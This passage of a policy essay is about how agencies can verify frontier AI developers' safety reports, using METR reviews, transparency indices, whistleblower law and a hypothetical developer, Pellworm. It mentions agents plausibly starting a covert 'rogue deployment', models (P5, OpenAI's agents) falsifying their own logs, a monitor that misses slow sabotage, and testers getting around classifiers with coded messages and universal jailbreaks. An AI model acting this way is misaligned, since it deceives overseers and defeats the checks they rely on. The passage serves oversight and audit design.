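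In May, METR (2026) again published two reviews, this time of Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR advised readers to use the original review, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. Agencies should ask auditors to keep both versions, because nobody can tell from the corrected report and its review alone how good the developer's first attempt was.

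These reviews mainly measure accuracy (whether the evidence supports the conclusion) and completeness. Reviewing can also make a report less timely. METR published its assessment of the February 11 report 29 days later, and its May review came more than two months after the month in the report's title. Anthropic volunteered for all of these reviews, so they don't show what reviewers would find in a reluctant developer's report.

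### METR's own risk report

METR then assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the four weeks from February 16. METR tested internal models, including their written reasoning, and gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report.

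In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the report's publication, but this was during a hacking test, so it doesn't confirm METR's conclusion about everyday use.

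The *Frontier Risk Report* measures risk rather than the quality of developers' filings, but an agency could still use it to check whether a filing is complete. If a company's internal-use summary for the same period did not mention the possibility of a rogue deployment, officials could ask why. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Agencies could require every auditor to make a similar statement, so that readers would know whether a redaction matters without learning what it hides.

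### Scores for frameworks and public disclosure

Reviewers without inside access can still measure how much a company has committed to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They explained each of the 780 scores and quoted the framework so that companies and other readers could check their judgments.

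Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Any company could have raised its score to 54 percent by matching the best of its peers on every criterion. The gap between the best practice and the median was widest for governance, at 75 percent against 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and none reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept.

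These scores measure how complete and specific companies' written commitments are, not what the companies do, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Siméon Campos, a co-author, had also helped develop the model framework behind the criteria, and a company could reasonably disagree with that framework's priorities. The study also predates the state reporting duties, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

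Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments when they rewrote their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, found the same at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of the companies it graded scored higher than a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

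*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' public disclosures on 100 indicators, from training data to a model's effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 40 points exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers had made several indicators harder and added four companies to the index, three of which scored poorly and one of which, DeepSeek, scored below average at 32. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, but the new criteria probably account for part of that. Some companies did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but did not publish these figures in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)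 also reports that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported these results and warned readers that the criteria had changed.

The index mainly measures how complete companies' public information is, and much of that information has little to do with catastrophic risk. Its most relevant finding is that companies usually published test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model may score well because its training data included the answers, so an agency can't rely on a published score without knowing the overlap.

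### What employees can reveal

If Pellworm never tested its monitor against slow sabotage, an auditor might not find any record of the decision, but the employees who would have run the test would know. Whistleblowers can therefore reveal omissions that agencies and auditors could not detect from a company's documents.

If five employees know of an omission and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent. That is close to the 27 percent chance that three careful agencies would notice it.

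California's SB 53 protects employees in safety roles from punishment for reporting dangers or violations, and bars developers from using contracts to silence them. Large frontier developers must have a channel for anonymous internal reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a developer retaliates, a court can order it to pay the employee's legal fees.

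SB 53 would not protect a Pellworm salesperson who reported a misleading filing. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a serious danger may not involve any.

SB 53's protections also exclude contractors and former employees, although the governor's panel recommended including them. Suppose four of the 12 people testing P5 without its safety filters are contractors. They may know more about its dangers than most of the staff, but Pellworm could end their contracts without giving a reason. A former employee can't be fired, but may fear a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, already covers former employees and many individual contractors. The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects employees in any role who report a substantial and specific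 danger to public health or safety.

An employee may misunderstand a test or know only some of the facts. An agency should therefore treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to ask for records, and it needs staff who can understand them.

### Whether audits certify only procedure

Critics often object that audits certify a company's procedures rather than its safety, which is true of audits that test only compliance. An auditor could confirm that Pellworm held every review its framework required without learning that the monitor misses slow sabotage. Gujarat's old audits were worse, since they certified many plants as clean when they weren't.

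Even so, some procedures make a company safer. Because Pellworm's reviewer asked for a second test by a different team, the company discovered that its monitor was weaker than it had thought. It is useful for an auditor to check that such tests take place, but the auditor also needs to see the results.

Outside testers can also examine the safeguards directly. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around them, including coded messages and "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of forbidden request. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

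No such test can prove a model is safe, because the next attacker may try something the testers didn't think of. An auditor should therefore report what the team tried and what happened. DIGIT would learn much more from "The monitor caught 41 of 50 attempts, and most of the misses were slow changes to data" than from "the safeguards are adequate".

### What agencies must be able to verify

An agency that can't check an auditor's work has to trust the auditor's report as well as the developer's. Agencies should at least be able to confirm that the tested model and monitor are the ones in use, see the raw results behind any claim, and order a new test with attempts the developer hasn't seen.

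Whoever checks a developer's report also needs to know that the logs are genuine. Unlike a factory, an AI model can falsify the records of its own activity. P5 wrote false log entries, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs. An auditor who relied on such logs could certify a false account even if no one at the company had lied. Developers should keep a copy of the logs where their models can't change it, and the agency should be able to compare that copy with the original logs.

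Many governments are not ready to check developers' reports independently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public information to assess 24 countries. Most had relatively well-developed institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

An agency does not need its own laboratory, however. In Gujarat, the back-checks were done by engineering colleges that never audited the plants in the study. The Binghamton research centre could do the same for DIGIT if it took no money from the developers it checked and the state authorized its staff to see confidential material.

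The agency needs the legal power to order the check. The European Commission and DIGIT can already demand further information, but California's emergency office would probably need new legislation before it could require Pellworm to hand over the transcripts of its 50 sabotage tests.
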